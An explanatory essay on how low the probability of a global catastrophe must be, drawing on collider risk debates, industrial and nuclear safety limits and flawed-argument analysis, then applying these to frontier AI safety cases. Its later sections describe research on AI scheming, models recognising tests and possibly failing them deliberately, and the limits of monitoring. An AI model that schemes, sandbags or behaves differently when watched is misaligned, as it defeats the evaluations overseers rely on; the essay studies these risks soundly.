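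A limit like this suits a single mission with one set of hardware much better than it suits thousands of laboratories. But the limit also covers the decades the samples would spend in a laboratory on Earth, and the advisers had no mandate to consider human error. Spread evenly over a century, a one-in-a-million risk is 1 in 100 million a year. In Lipsitch and Inglesby's data, each biosafety level 3 laboratory had an infected worker about once every 500 years. The building that receives the Martian samples would have stronger containment, but its staff would need to be about 200,000 times more reliable, and they would have to contain particles far too small to see.

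## Extending everyday safety limits to the death of everyone

No regulator has set a limit on the probability of killing everyone. The usual way to derive one is to take a limit that society already applies to small accidents and tighten it as the death toll rises. If a factory may have a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of killing ten people, the same rule might allow it a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a hundred. Limits extended this way to 8 billion deaths differ by a factor of more than ten trillion, mostly because of different assumptions about how quickly the limit should tighten.

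### Kent's three ceilings

Kent worked through the method for particle colliders and arrived at three ceilings, each stricter than the last.

Kent's first argument starts from the idea that an experiment certain to kill one person has more than a negligible effect on safety. About 6 billion people were alive when Kent wrote, so keeping expected deaths below one requires the probability of killing everyone to be below about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, and Kent says it should be well below. With 8 billion people, the limit is 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰. This limit covers the whole experiment, so a collider that runs for ten years would have to stay below about 10⁻¹¹ a year.

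Most of the bounds that physicists derived for RHIC from the survival of the Moon and stars fail this test. The main star bound, 1 in 50 million, allows up to 120 expected deaths, or 160 with today's population. The weakest lunar bound allows up to 60,000, or 80,000 today. Only the strongest bound, 1 in 50 billion, keeps expected deaths below one, at about an eighth. Kent doubts that even a 1 in 8 chance of killing someone is negligible.

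To make these figures concrete, Kent imagines that the collider was certain to kill a known number of people, perhaps through radiation. He guesses that most people would accept no more than ten deaths, and is confident that the US government would not have approved a machine certain to kill 120.

The second ceiling comes from British rules on radioactive waste. The National Radiological Protection Board required the yearly risk of serious harm from a disposal site to be below 1 in 100,000 for the people most exposed to it. Operators had to keep looking for improvements until the risk was below 1 in a million, and the risk from rare natural events also had to be below that level. An accident would typically kill fewer than ten people, and Kent assumes five. A 1 in a million yearly chance of killing five people amounts to 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths a year. For an event that would kill all 6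 billion people in the world, the same expected deaths correspond to a yearly probability of 8 × 10⁻¹⁶, which Kent rounds to 10⁻¹⁵.

Kent started from the stricter of the board's two main figures. The general limit of 1 in 100,000 would give a ceiling ten times higher. A larger difficulty is that the board's rules limit the risk to each individual. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's risk of dying in it equals the probability that it happens, so a project with a yearly risk just under 1 in a million would satisfy an individual limit of 1 in a million without any scaling. The two readings of the rule give limits that differ by a factor of more than a billion.

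TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, explains why regulators do not rely on individual limits alone. Suppose a model of car has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing someone through a technical fault. A thousand of these cars would cause an average of one death a century, and 10 million would cause 100 deaths a year, although each car is just as safe. Regulators therefore set separate limits on the total harm. Kent's scaling derives such a limit from an individual one, which is reasonable, but the board did not choose its figure for that purpose.

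The third ceiling includes future generations. Kent supposes that the Earth could support 10 billion people, each living for 100 years, for another billion years. That comes to 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ / 10² = 10¹⁷ lives, about ten million times the number of people alive now. The third ceiling is therefore ten million times stricter than the second, at 10⁻²² a year.

| Ceiling | Kent's figure | With 8 billion people | Period |
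|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than one expected death | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Whole experiment |
| Scaled from the waste rules | 10⁻¹⁵ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | Per year |
| The same, counting future generations | 10⁻²² | 6 × 10⁻²³ | Per year |

The figure in the last row is the least secure. Kent assumes only a "reasonable chance" that humanity lasts a billion years, but counts all the lives as if that were certain. If the chance were 1 in 1,000, the ceiling would rise to about 10⁻¹⁹. He finds some support for counting future lives in the board's rule that future people deserve at least as much protection as people alive now. But that rule is about protecting future people from buried waste, not about whether it would be a loss if they never existed. Kent concedes that it is hard to say who would bear such a loss.

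### Is it absurd to multiply by the world's population?

Alvaro de Rújula led CERN's panel on the danger and had helped derive the star bound. He told New Scientist in 2000 that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

He had a point, because the star bound is an upper limit on the probability, not an estimate of it. If current theory is right, the true probability is zero, and so is the expected number of deaths. Kent accepts this but replies that anyone who relies on the bound alone must be willing to go ahead even if the true probability is as high as the bound. Anyone unwilling to do so needs another argument, such as the theoretical case against strangelets.

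Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) handles this differently. Its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* says that comparisons with its risk levels should use realistic or best estimates, with reasonably conservative assumptions where that is impractical. Under that approach, a weak bound would not by itself count against a collider, but the RHIC reviewers would have had to give a best estimate of the probability, which they never did.

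De Rújula's remark could also mean that expected deaths are a poor measure even when the probability is known. People routinely ignore a personal risk of 1 in 50 million. Kent answers with two principles from the theory of rational choice. One is risk aversion: a gamble is at least as bad as its average cost, which is why it can be sensible to buy insurance even though the insurer expects to profit. The other is that each further death costs society at least as much as the one before. If C(N) is the cost of N deaths, the two together give

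cost of the gamble ≥ p × C(N) ≥ C(pN)

A 1 in 50 million chance of killing all 6 billion people amounts to 120 expected deaths, so the gamble is at least as bad as the certain death of 120 people, and a risk-averse person would consider it worse.

People don't reliably follow these principles. Rheinberger and Treich, in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, reviewed studies of how people judge risks to society. They define catastrophe aversion as a preference for the less variable of two options with the same average loss. Someone with this preference would choose 100 certain deaths over a 1% chance of 10,000 deaths. The review found more evidence against catastrophe aversion than for it. Choosing the gamble is understandable, since it offers a 99% chance that nobody dies.

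Other research is mixed on how people react to large death tolls. *The More Who Die, the Less We Care* (Bhatia, Walasek and colleagues) describes "psychic numbing", in which compassion fails to keep up with the number of deaths. *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* (Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic) notes that people react more strongly to rare events that kill many at once than to the same number of deaths spread over time.

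These findings weaken any claim that the public wants large accidents to be disproportionately rare. They weaken Kent's reply less, because it assumes only that the millionth death matters as much as the first. To reject his conclusion, de Rújula would have to say that some deaths count for less because many other people die at the same time.

### Scaling an F-N curve

F-N curves already contain a rule for how limits should change with the death toll, so extending one seems less arbitrary than scaling up a rule about radioactive waste. TU Delft gives the general form of the limit as

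F(N) ≤ C / N^α

where F(N) is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, C sets the height of the line, and α is its slope on a graph with logarithmic axes. With a slope of 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. Engineers call this risk neutral. With a slope of 2, which they call risk averse, it must be a hundred times rarer.

The British criterion, which HSE proposes for a major industrial site, is at most 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 or more. It is a single point with no slope, and HSE refers readers elsewhere for ways to extend it to other death tolls. With a slope of 1, C is 50 / 5,000, or 0.01. The limit for 8 billion deaths is then

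0.01 / (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹² a year

The Dutch criterion for hazardous installations has C = 0.001 and a slope of 2, which gives

0.001 / (8 × 10⁹)² ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year

Neither criterion separates acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. HSE's criterion marks the top of the tolerable band, within which the ALARP duty still applies. Dutch authorities may accept an installation's risk above or below their line, but must give reasons either way.

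The Dutch limit is 500 times stricter than the British one at 50 deaths and 80 billion times stricter at 8 billion. Almost all of the difference at 8 billion comes from the slope. When the number of deaths rises 160 million times, from 50 to 8 billion, a limit with a slope of 1 is divided by 160 million once, and a limit with a slope of 2 is divided by it twice. Even if two limits agree at 50 deaths and their slopes are 1 and 1.2, the steeper one is 44 times stricter at 8 billion. At 5,000 deaths it is only 2.5 times stricter, which would be hard to notice among the other uncertainties at a chemical plant.

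A rule that a Dutch advisory committee on flood defences proposed shows how a slope of 2 can arise. The committee wanted to limit the expected number of deaths a year plus three times the standard deviation, a measure of how much the number varies. For an accident with probability p that kills N people, the expected number is pN and the standard deviation is about N√p. When p is tiny, the second is much larger, so the rule is roughly

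3N√p ≤ L, or p ≤ (L/3)² / N²

where L is the limit for the whole country. The N² in the result is the slope of 2. TU Delft shows that the rule matches the official criterion if L is three deaths and the country has 1,000 installations to share it. For a single project with no others like it, C would be 1 instead of 0.001, and the ceiling for 8 billion deaths would rise a thousandfold, to about 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ a year.

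The Dutch government does not use a slope of 2 for every hazard. *How safe is safe enough?*, a Dutch thesis on industrial and flood safety, points out that cost-benefit analyses for Dutch flood defences value deaths in direct proportion to their number. A flood can kill far more people than an accident at most chemical plants, so if the slope of 2 expressed a settled national aversion to large disasters, we would expect the flood analyses to use it too.

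### Nuclear and aviation limits

Nuclear power and aviation provide two more starting points. Under ONR's draft, accidents at a nuclear site that would kill 100 or more people, including later deaths from radiation, are unacceptable if their frequency is above 1 in 100,000 a year. Below 1 in 10 million a year, inspectors should not press for further improvements. The corresponding figures for one person's risk of death from an accident are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year.

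Koessler and colleagues report that US aviation rules limit each type of failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one per billion flight-hours, the same as in Europe. European regulators allowed for a hundred possible failures of this kind per aircraft, which gives a combined limit of one per 10 million hours. At that rate, an airliner that carries 200 people and flies 3,000 hours a year would have a 3 in 10,000 chance of such a failure each year.

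The table scales all these limits to 8 billion deaths. The airliner's death toll and flying hours are illustrative, and the Dutch row uses the point on the line for ten deaths.

| Starting point | Deaths | Yearly limit | Scaled with slope 1 | Scaled with slope 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner, all system failures | 200 | 3 in 10,000 | 8 × 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| British industrial site | 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 8 × 10⁻²¹ |
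| British nuclear site | 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.6 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Dutch installation | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ |
| British waste rule, as Kent reads it | 5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 4 × 10⁻²⁵ |

With a slope of 1, the choice of industry changes the resulting limit by a factor of about 12,000. Changing the slope to 2 lowers every limit by a factor of at least 40 million. The airliner has the most lenient limit and is the only case in which nearly everyone at risk chose to be there.

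Even the airliner figure is about 400,000 times lower than the three-in-a-million risk that Compton reportedly accepted for the first atomic test. Compton was deciding in wartime, and HSE says that what is tolerable may differ in peace and war. He was also deciding about a single event, while these limits are yearly. But ONR tells inspectors that the case for a short period of high risk should not rely solely on averaging the risk over a longer period.

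### The asteroid test

Another approach avoids scaling by comparing a man-made extinction risk with a natural one. Kent calls it the asteroid test. He puts the chance of a 10 km asteroid hitting the Earth at 10⁻⁸ a year, and divides this by up to ten because some people might survive. Under the test, a new extinction risk is acceptable if it is below about 10⁻⁹ a year or, in a stricter version, far below it.

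People involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven discussed the test as a possible justification for their experiments, and it appears in a Brookhaven memo from February 2000. The test would have been much easier to pass than Kent's ceilings. Spread over ten years, the main star bound for RHIC is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, which is within the range for asteroids but still allows 120 expected deaths over the ten years.

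Kent says that many thoughtful people find this kind of argument reasonable, while many equally thoughtful people find it entirely irrational. He agrees that it is irrational, because one large risk is no reason to add another that people could easily avoid, and natural dangers don't normally entitle anyone to endanger others. Everyone now alive will very probably die within 120 years, but that would not excuse an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent.

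He also objects that the asteroid risk is not fixed, since people can search for asteroids and perhaps deflect them. This objection is stronger now that astronomers have found nearly all the near-Earth asteroids of that size and no threat among them. The remaining natural risk is probably lower than the long-run average, so a collider that passed the test in 2000 might fail it today.

The test works best with a large safety margin. Calogero (2001), in *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?*, suggests that a man-made risk of total catastrophe should be smaller than any natural one by a factor of between ten and 10,000. Using the largest margin, he would probably approve a worthwhile project if reliably assured that its risk was below one in a trillion a year. He expects many people to want a lower limit or to accept only zero, and replies that zero is unattainable because, according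 to physics, even breathing has some minuscule chance of ending the world.

One advantage of this version is that its yardstick is an event of the right size, so nobody has to choose a slope. Another is that safety regulators make similar comparisons. HSE defends its 1 in a million level for individuals partly by noting that people already face about a 1 in 100 chance of dying each year, averaged over a lifetime. That chance is 10,000 times higher, the same ratio as Calogero's largest margin.

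A one in a trillion risk also comes to only 0.008 expected deaths a year, so Kent's comparison with an industry that kills 10,000 people is a weak objection to allowing it. The comparison is a stronger objection to the basic test, which would allow eight expected deaths a year. Calogero's limit is close to the British F-N criterion scaled with a slope of 1, but this is weak support for the limit, because his range of margins would also have allowed one a thousand times higher.

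How safe any such limit is depends on how many projects take that much risk. Calogero intends his for large projects that need a lot of money and expertise, and worries about dangerous work that a few people could do, such as some genetic engineering. If each of 8 billion people separately took a one-in-a-trillion risk of killing everyone each year, the total risk would be about 0.8% a year, and humanity would have less than an even chance of surviving a century.

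### From tens of deaths to billions

The British criterion is based on a judgement about one place, Canvey Island, and applying it to the whole world goes far beyond anything ministers considered.

The line may not continue that far. TU Delft notes that regulators can give F-N limits cut-offs. A vertical cut-off rules out accidents above a certain size, however rare they are. A horizontal one stops the line from falling below some frequency, so larger accidents beyond that point need not be any rarer. Depending on the cut-off added, the same British or Dutch criterion could forbid every risk to humanity or permit risks far above the scaled figures.

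On a straight line, the deaths of the last survivors also count like any others. The limit for killing all of humanity is only about 1% stricter than the limit for killing 99% of it if the slope is 1, or 2% stricter if the slope is 2. Kent asks whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone and leaving the planet habitable. Anyone who thinks so needs the limit to drop suddenly at the end of the line, by a factor of ten million on Kent's estimate of future lives. He thinks policy should follow the majority view, but that too few people have debated the question for anyone to know what that view is.

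Some critics told Kent that such strict ceilings would halt progress. He replied that nobody had yet identified the activities that would have to stop, and that more theoretical work and cautious preliminary experiments could almost certainly have made the risk bounds for RHIC much tighter. The second point is plausible for a collider, where the bounds were weak partly because few people had worked on them, but it doesn't show that anyone could demonstrate a risk as low as 10⁻²².

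The scaled figures are more useful for checking whether someone's judgements are consistent. A chemical plant at HSE's limit, with a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of killing 50 people, causes 0.01 expected deaths a year. A project with a 1 in a million chance each year of killing everyone causes 8,000. Anyone who would close the plant for exceeding its limit but allow the project values a death in the global catastrophe at less than 1/800,000 of a death at the plant, unless they can point to some other difference between the two. This comparison doesn't require assuming a slope, and it gives much stronger grounds for rejecting a risk of 1 in a million a year than for setting any particular ceiling.

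For the worst nuclear accidents, ONR's draft adds a further test to the scaled frequency. Operators should show that they have "practically eliminated" any sequence of events that could lead to a large or early release of radioactivity, either because the sequence is physically impossible or because safety measures make it extremely unlikely, "with a high degree of confidence". The principle gives no number for the likelihood or the confidence.

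## The chance that the safety argument is wrong

ONR's phrase "with a high degree of confidence" concerns how far to trust the argument behind a probability of disaster, which the probability itself leaves out. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) explains why this matters most when the stated risk is tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg wrote it as researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, when the LHC was about to start.

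Suppose that scientists report a one in a billion chance of catastrophe. That figure is right only if their argument is sound. If X stands for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

The scientists have reported P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if their argument holds. P(X|not A) is the chance if the argument contains a serious flaw. Suppose that one in a thousand such arguments is seriously flawed, and that the chance of catastrophe in those cases is only one in a thousand. The second term of the formula is then one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk, so the scientists' figure hardly affects the total.

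The same applies when experts call a disaster impossible, as CERN's policy committee did. That judgement sets P(X|A) to zero but does not change the second half of the formula.

Nearly any doubt about a safety argument raises a risk estimate of one in a billion. Doubt could in principle lower the estimate too, but a number that small has almost no room to fall. The same doubts would barely change an estimate of 10%.

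### Theory, model and calculation

Model error is the possibility that the theory, model or calculation behind a risk figure is wrong. Ord and colleagues treat the three parts separately. For an asteroid, the theory is the physics of gravity. The model includes the asteroid's measured position and speed and the choice of which other planets to include. The calculation turns these into a probability of impact. The argument is sound only if all three parts are good enough for the purpose:

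P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

Here T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate, and C that the calculation is correct. P(C) is not conditional on T or M because people can do the arithmetic correctly on a bad model.

| Part | A known failure |
|---|---|
| Theory | Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay warms it from within |
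| Model | The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb, tested in 1954, neglected the part that lithium-7 would play, and it exploded with 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 |
| Calculation | NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric |

No one has measured how often risk assessments contain serious errors, so Ord and colleagues look at other fields. Biomedical journals had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but one statistical analysis suggested the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time, although lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

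These rates are only a rough guide. Retractions miss flaws that nobody has noticed, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher. But most of the errors in the two journals came from rounding and copying, and many would not have changed a conclusion. Physicists may also make fewer mistakes than medical researchers. One in a thousand is a reasonable, perhaps optimistic, guess for the chance that a single careful paper has a serious flaw.

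Each step in an argument is another chance for a mistake. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the star argument that Dar and colleagues used to bound the risk from RHIC at 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one. The extra risk from this possibility would exceed the bound unless the chance of disaster, given a mistake, was below about 1 in 1.5 million a year.

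Ord and colleagues also give an example of an error in this debate. RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the flaw in treating the Earth's survival as evidence of safety. If Kent is right that their correction is also mistaken, the example supports Ord and colleagues' point even more strongly.

### The 0.15% condition for the Large Hadron Collider

For the LHC, Ord and colleagues work backwards from an acceptable number of expected deaths. About 6.5 billion people were alive. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from running the machine, the probability of disaster must be below

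1,000 / (6.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

The second half of the formula must therefore be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Ord and colleagues suppose that only one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality has a serious flaw, which they consider a generous assumption. Dividing 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ by 1 in 10,000 gives 0.0015, so the collider is acceptable only if the chance of disaster, given a flawed argument, is below 0.15%. They think assuming such a low figure would be overly bold without a substantial argument for it.

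The 0.15% figure depends on how they measure harm. Like Kent, they treat a risk as at least as bad as the number of deaths expected from it. They leave out future generations, and including them would make the condition much stricter. The limit of 1,000 expected deaths is only an illustration, and is far more lenient than anything Kent considered acceptable. With a limit of one expected death, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed would have to be below about 1 in 650,000.

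### Why a flawed argument may not matter

A mistake in an argument for safety does not make a disaster likely. A bridge is often strong enough even when an engineer finds an error in the calculations for it. The gaps Kent found in the bounds for RHIC did not weaken the theoretical case against dangerous strangelets. The LHC could destroy the Earth only if several unlikely things about nature were true, and an error in a paper about white dwarfs would not make them true.

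Ord and colleagues accept that P(X|not A) is the hardest number to estimate, and that few people would claim to know it. Its value depends heavily on what counts as a flaw. If any serious mistake in a safety paper counts, flaws are fairly common but most are harmless. Disaster is much more likely given a flaw if the word means that every reason for thinking the collider safe has failed at once, but such flaws are extremely rare. The retraction figures cover the common kind of mistake, so they shouldn't be combined with a high chance of disaster. 0.15% therefore does not seem a difficult condition for the LHC to meet, but the 1 in 650,000 that goes with a limit of one death is much harder to defend.

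Independent arguments also help a great deal, as Ord and colleagues point out. They praise Giddings and Mangano's paper for giving three reasons why colliders are safe. The first is that black holes should evaporate. The second is that any that did not evaporate should also be unable to lose their electric charge, so those made by cosmic rays would have been dangerous too. The third is that white dwarfs have survived. Suppose, as an illustration, that each reason has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them are wrong is one in a million. Even if disaster then had a 10% chance, the total risk would be 1 in 10 million, which is within the limit of 1,000 expected deaths. But all three reasons draw on theories of gravity, so a deep enough mistake there could undermine more than one.

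The formula also applies to their own paper. Even if there were a 90% chance that they were wrong and people should take reports at face value, the one-in-a-billion probability from the first example would rise to about one in 10 million.

### The chain reaction that could not happen

Sometimes a flaw in a safety argument does make the feared event likely. Anders Sandberg, one of the three researchers, describes such a case in his blog post *Don't Worry*, named after a 1940 *Scientific American* article about the fear that uranium experiments might blow up New York.

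When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which can split other atoms. French physicists had set off this process in a large mass of uranium under water and found that it died out, because most of the neutrons were too fast to split more atoms. The team cautioned that this might be true only of their experiment, but according to the article, most scientists thought it was very likely true in general.

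The experiment was sound, but engineers could change the conditions. They could build a reactor by slowing the neutrons with a suitable material, or a bomb by using a form of uranium or plutonium that fast neutrons split easily. Compton's Chicago laboratory had a working reactor by the end of 1942, and the first bomb exploded in 1945.

Sandberg concludes that evidence from familiar conditions supports a claim of safety only if nobody can change the conditions, if the result extends smoothly to new ones, or if the danger depends on the thing shown to be impossible. The cosmic-ray arguments do fairly well by this standard, because collisions at least as violent as those in colliders already occur in nature. The 1940 argument failed because people could purify plutonium, which does not happen in nature.

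He sees the same weakness in claims that AI will stay safe because it is too unreliable to improve itself or carry out harmful plans. That may be true of the systems tested so far, but thousands of engineers are working to make the next ones more reliable. P(X|not A) can be tiny when a disaster would require an unlucky fact about physics, but it is much harder to keep small when people are trying to remove the limitation that the safety argument relies on.

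### A safety case for an AI model

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, and some AI companies now include it in their published frameworks. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises the AI versions for relying too much on tests of a finished model. It argues that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence.

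Suppose a developer concludes that its new model has a one in a billion chance of causing a global catastrophe in a year of use. The table shows the total risk for different degrees of trust in that conclusion. All the numbers are invented.

| Chance that the safety case is seriously flawed | Total risk if a flaw means a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe | If it means 1 in 10,000 | If it means 1 in 1,000,000 |
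|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 90 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 10 million | 1 in 500 million |

The developer's one-in-a-billion figure makes a real difference only in the bottom right-hand corner. Reaching that corner requires good evidence that the model would be harmless even if the safety case were wrong. The safe record of earlier, weaker models is some evidence, but it comes from familiar conditions, and evidence of that kind misled people in 1940.

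A safety case with a flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 also looks out of reach at present. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examined one small part of a case about cyberattacks. That part held only if all seven of its judgements were right. To be 95% confident in its conclusion, a developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each judgement, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. They expected this to be extremely hard, and the full case was much larger. The calculation assumes that the judgements are independent and equally certain, and a case with several separate lines of support could justify more confidence. But if a developer has 5% doubt about its case, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw must be below 1 in 50,000 to keep the total risk to one in a million.

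### What reviewers found in a real case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. To do so, the model would need great skill at hiding its actions and awareness of its own situation, and tests suggested that it had neither. Outside reviewers examined the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised its clarity but were unsure whether the company had used it to decide on deployment or meant it only as research.

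They found weaknesses in both the theory and the model, in Ord and colleagues' sense of those terms. The theory was that severe harm requires stealth, but in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, although nobody was hiding anything. An AI system with enough access might do similar damage by mistake. The model was weak because the tests mostly covered Gemini working alone in a single session, whereas in real use it might have tools, memory and help from other software.

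The tests also overlapped. Of the eleven that measured awareness, nine checked essentially the same thing, whether the model would notice that it had to change a settings file to finish its task. The reviewers counted about three distinct tests. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model with the dangerous ability has a 1 in 10 chance of failing any one test, and looks harmless only if it fails them all. It would fail eleven independent tests once in 100 billion times, but three independent tests once in 1,000. If there is also a 5% chance that it deliberately fails every test, the chance that it looks harmless is at least 5%, however many tests the developer adds.

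Dung and Mai (2025) find a similar overlap among AI safeguards. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, they checked seven methods of making AI safe for seven general ways such methods might fail, and tentatively concluded that the methods share many of these weaknesses.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell when people are testing it could undermine many tests at once. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the models picked out the test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones. The experiment measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, and they may not think about it unprompted.

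A model's ability to recognise a test matters for safety only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on this is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers altered models' awareness of being tested. Safety-related behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another experiment, adding or removing a model's statements that it was being tested had little or no effect on its answers. Still, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on one model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. This was sensible because the evaluator could not tell whether good behaviour in the test would continue outside it.

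### How far testing can go

Even if a model behaved identically in tests and in use, showing that it was safe would take an enormous number of tests. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely, which suggests a failure rate below about one in a million miles if driving conditions stay the same. By the reasoning physicists applied to cosmic rays, three million sessions without a catastrophe would show with 95% confidence that the chance per session is below one in a million. If people then used the model a billion times a year, that bound would still allow a thousand catastrophes a year. Showing with the same confidence that the yearly risk is below one in a million would take about 3 × 10¹⁵ sessions without a catastrophe.

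Testing is much better at finding common problems. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) devised a statistical rule for when a developer can stop testing. When they tried it on records of real sessions with AI systems that write software, it took about 3,000 sessions on average to establish that the chance of a new type of failure in the next session was below 10%. They acknowledge that no amount of sampling can limit the expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

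The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case say that systems capable of severe harm typically need failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and that no known method can show this just by observing a system's behaviour from outside. Engineers in other industries also use evidence from the design, the development process and experience with similar systems. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) notes that regulators approve machines that nobody has built yet, because they can check the argument against established theory and earlier machines. A superintelligent AI would have no predecessors and no mature theory, so reviewers could judge only the quality of the reasoning.

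For less extreme systems, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend adding other controls around the AI and deploying it gradually. How much an extra control helps depends on whether it shares the weaknesses of the existing ones. If there is still a 5% chance after testing that a model is deceptive in a way this kind of test can't detect, another such test leaves that chance at 5%. An independent control that stops the resulting harm half the time would cut the chance of harm to 2.5% or less.

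## What these thresholds would demand of frontier AI

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has compared the risks of AI with the limits used in older fields. He thinks people would accept a risk of extinction from AI of about 1 in 100 million a year.

Russell gave the figure on 2 December 2025, in pre-trial testimony for Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI over its change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company. It drew attention in May 2026, when PC Gamer reported it from the trial documents in *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. A questioner had asked whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk of extinction from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that at least matches people at every kind of thinking. Russell gave no percentage, but said the risk needed to be no worse than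 "the background risk that we face from asteroids and so on", and that nothing the heads of AI companies had said suggested it was anywhere near that low.

OpenAI had asked the court to exclude Russell's testimony, calling his views "speculative" and "alarmist". The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court* points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed a warning about extinction too. The judge ruled that Russell could not discuss extinction in front of the jury, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*, so the jury had no occasion to weigh his figure. eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* explains that his role at the trial was to describe the pressure on companies and countries to reach AGI first.

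### Where 1 in 100 million comes from

The comparison with asteroids matches published figures. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that an asteroid has about a 1 in a million chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe, or 1 in 100 million a year. But Ord puts the total risk from all natural causes, including supervolcanoes and exploding stars, at 1 in 10,000 per century. Someone who took Russell's "and so on" literally could therefore argue for a threshold of 1 in a million a year, which is a hundred times laxer. Kent's objection to the asteroid test, that the existence of a natural danger doesn't justify adding another, applies to both thresholds.

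Russell also argues from nuclear power. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (Whitworth, 2025), he says that if an acceptable chance of a meltdown is 1 in 10 million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a billion. Koch reports in *Germansplaining* that at a Munich conference in January 2026, Russell started from a meltdown risk of 1 in a million and still arrived at 1 in 100 million for extinction. The American figure for serious damage to a reactor core is 1 in 10,000 a year, which is laxer than either of Russell's meltdown figures.

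Russell's limit for extinction is only ten to a hundred times stricter than the limit for a meltdown, which is a surprisingly small difference. If a meltdown would kill 100 people, extinction would kill 80 million times as many. Scaling a 1 in 10 million limit for a meltdown in proportion to deaths would give a limit of about 1 in 800 trillion for extinction. Russell's threshold also allows 80 expected deaths a year, which Kent would consider far too many. It is best read as a round number that people with quite different views on caution could agree on, though he has not cited any survey of what they would accept.

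Russell has also given different figures for how far AI exceeds the threshold. He told Whitworth that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, but in Munich he put the factor at 10 million. The Munich figure compares a one in ten chance of extinction over an unspecified period with an annual limit. If the one in ten is spread over a decade, the factor is about a million, and over a century it is about 100,000.

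### The Compton constant

Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who had earlier worked on collider risks with Bostrom, wants AI companies to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that people lose control of a superintelligent AI. In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he said it was not enough for a company to feel good about its system. He said his own calculation gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

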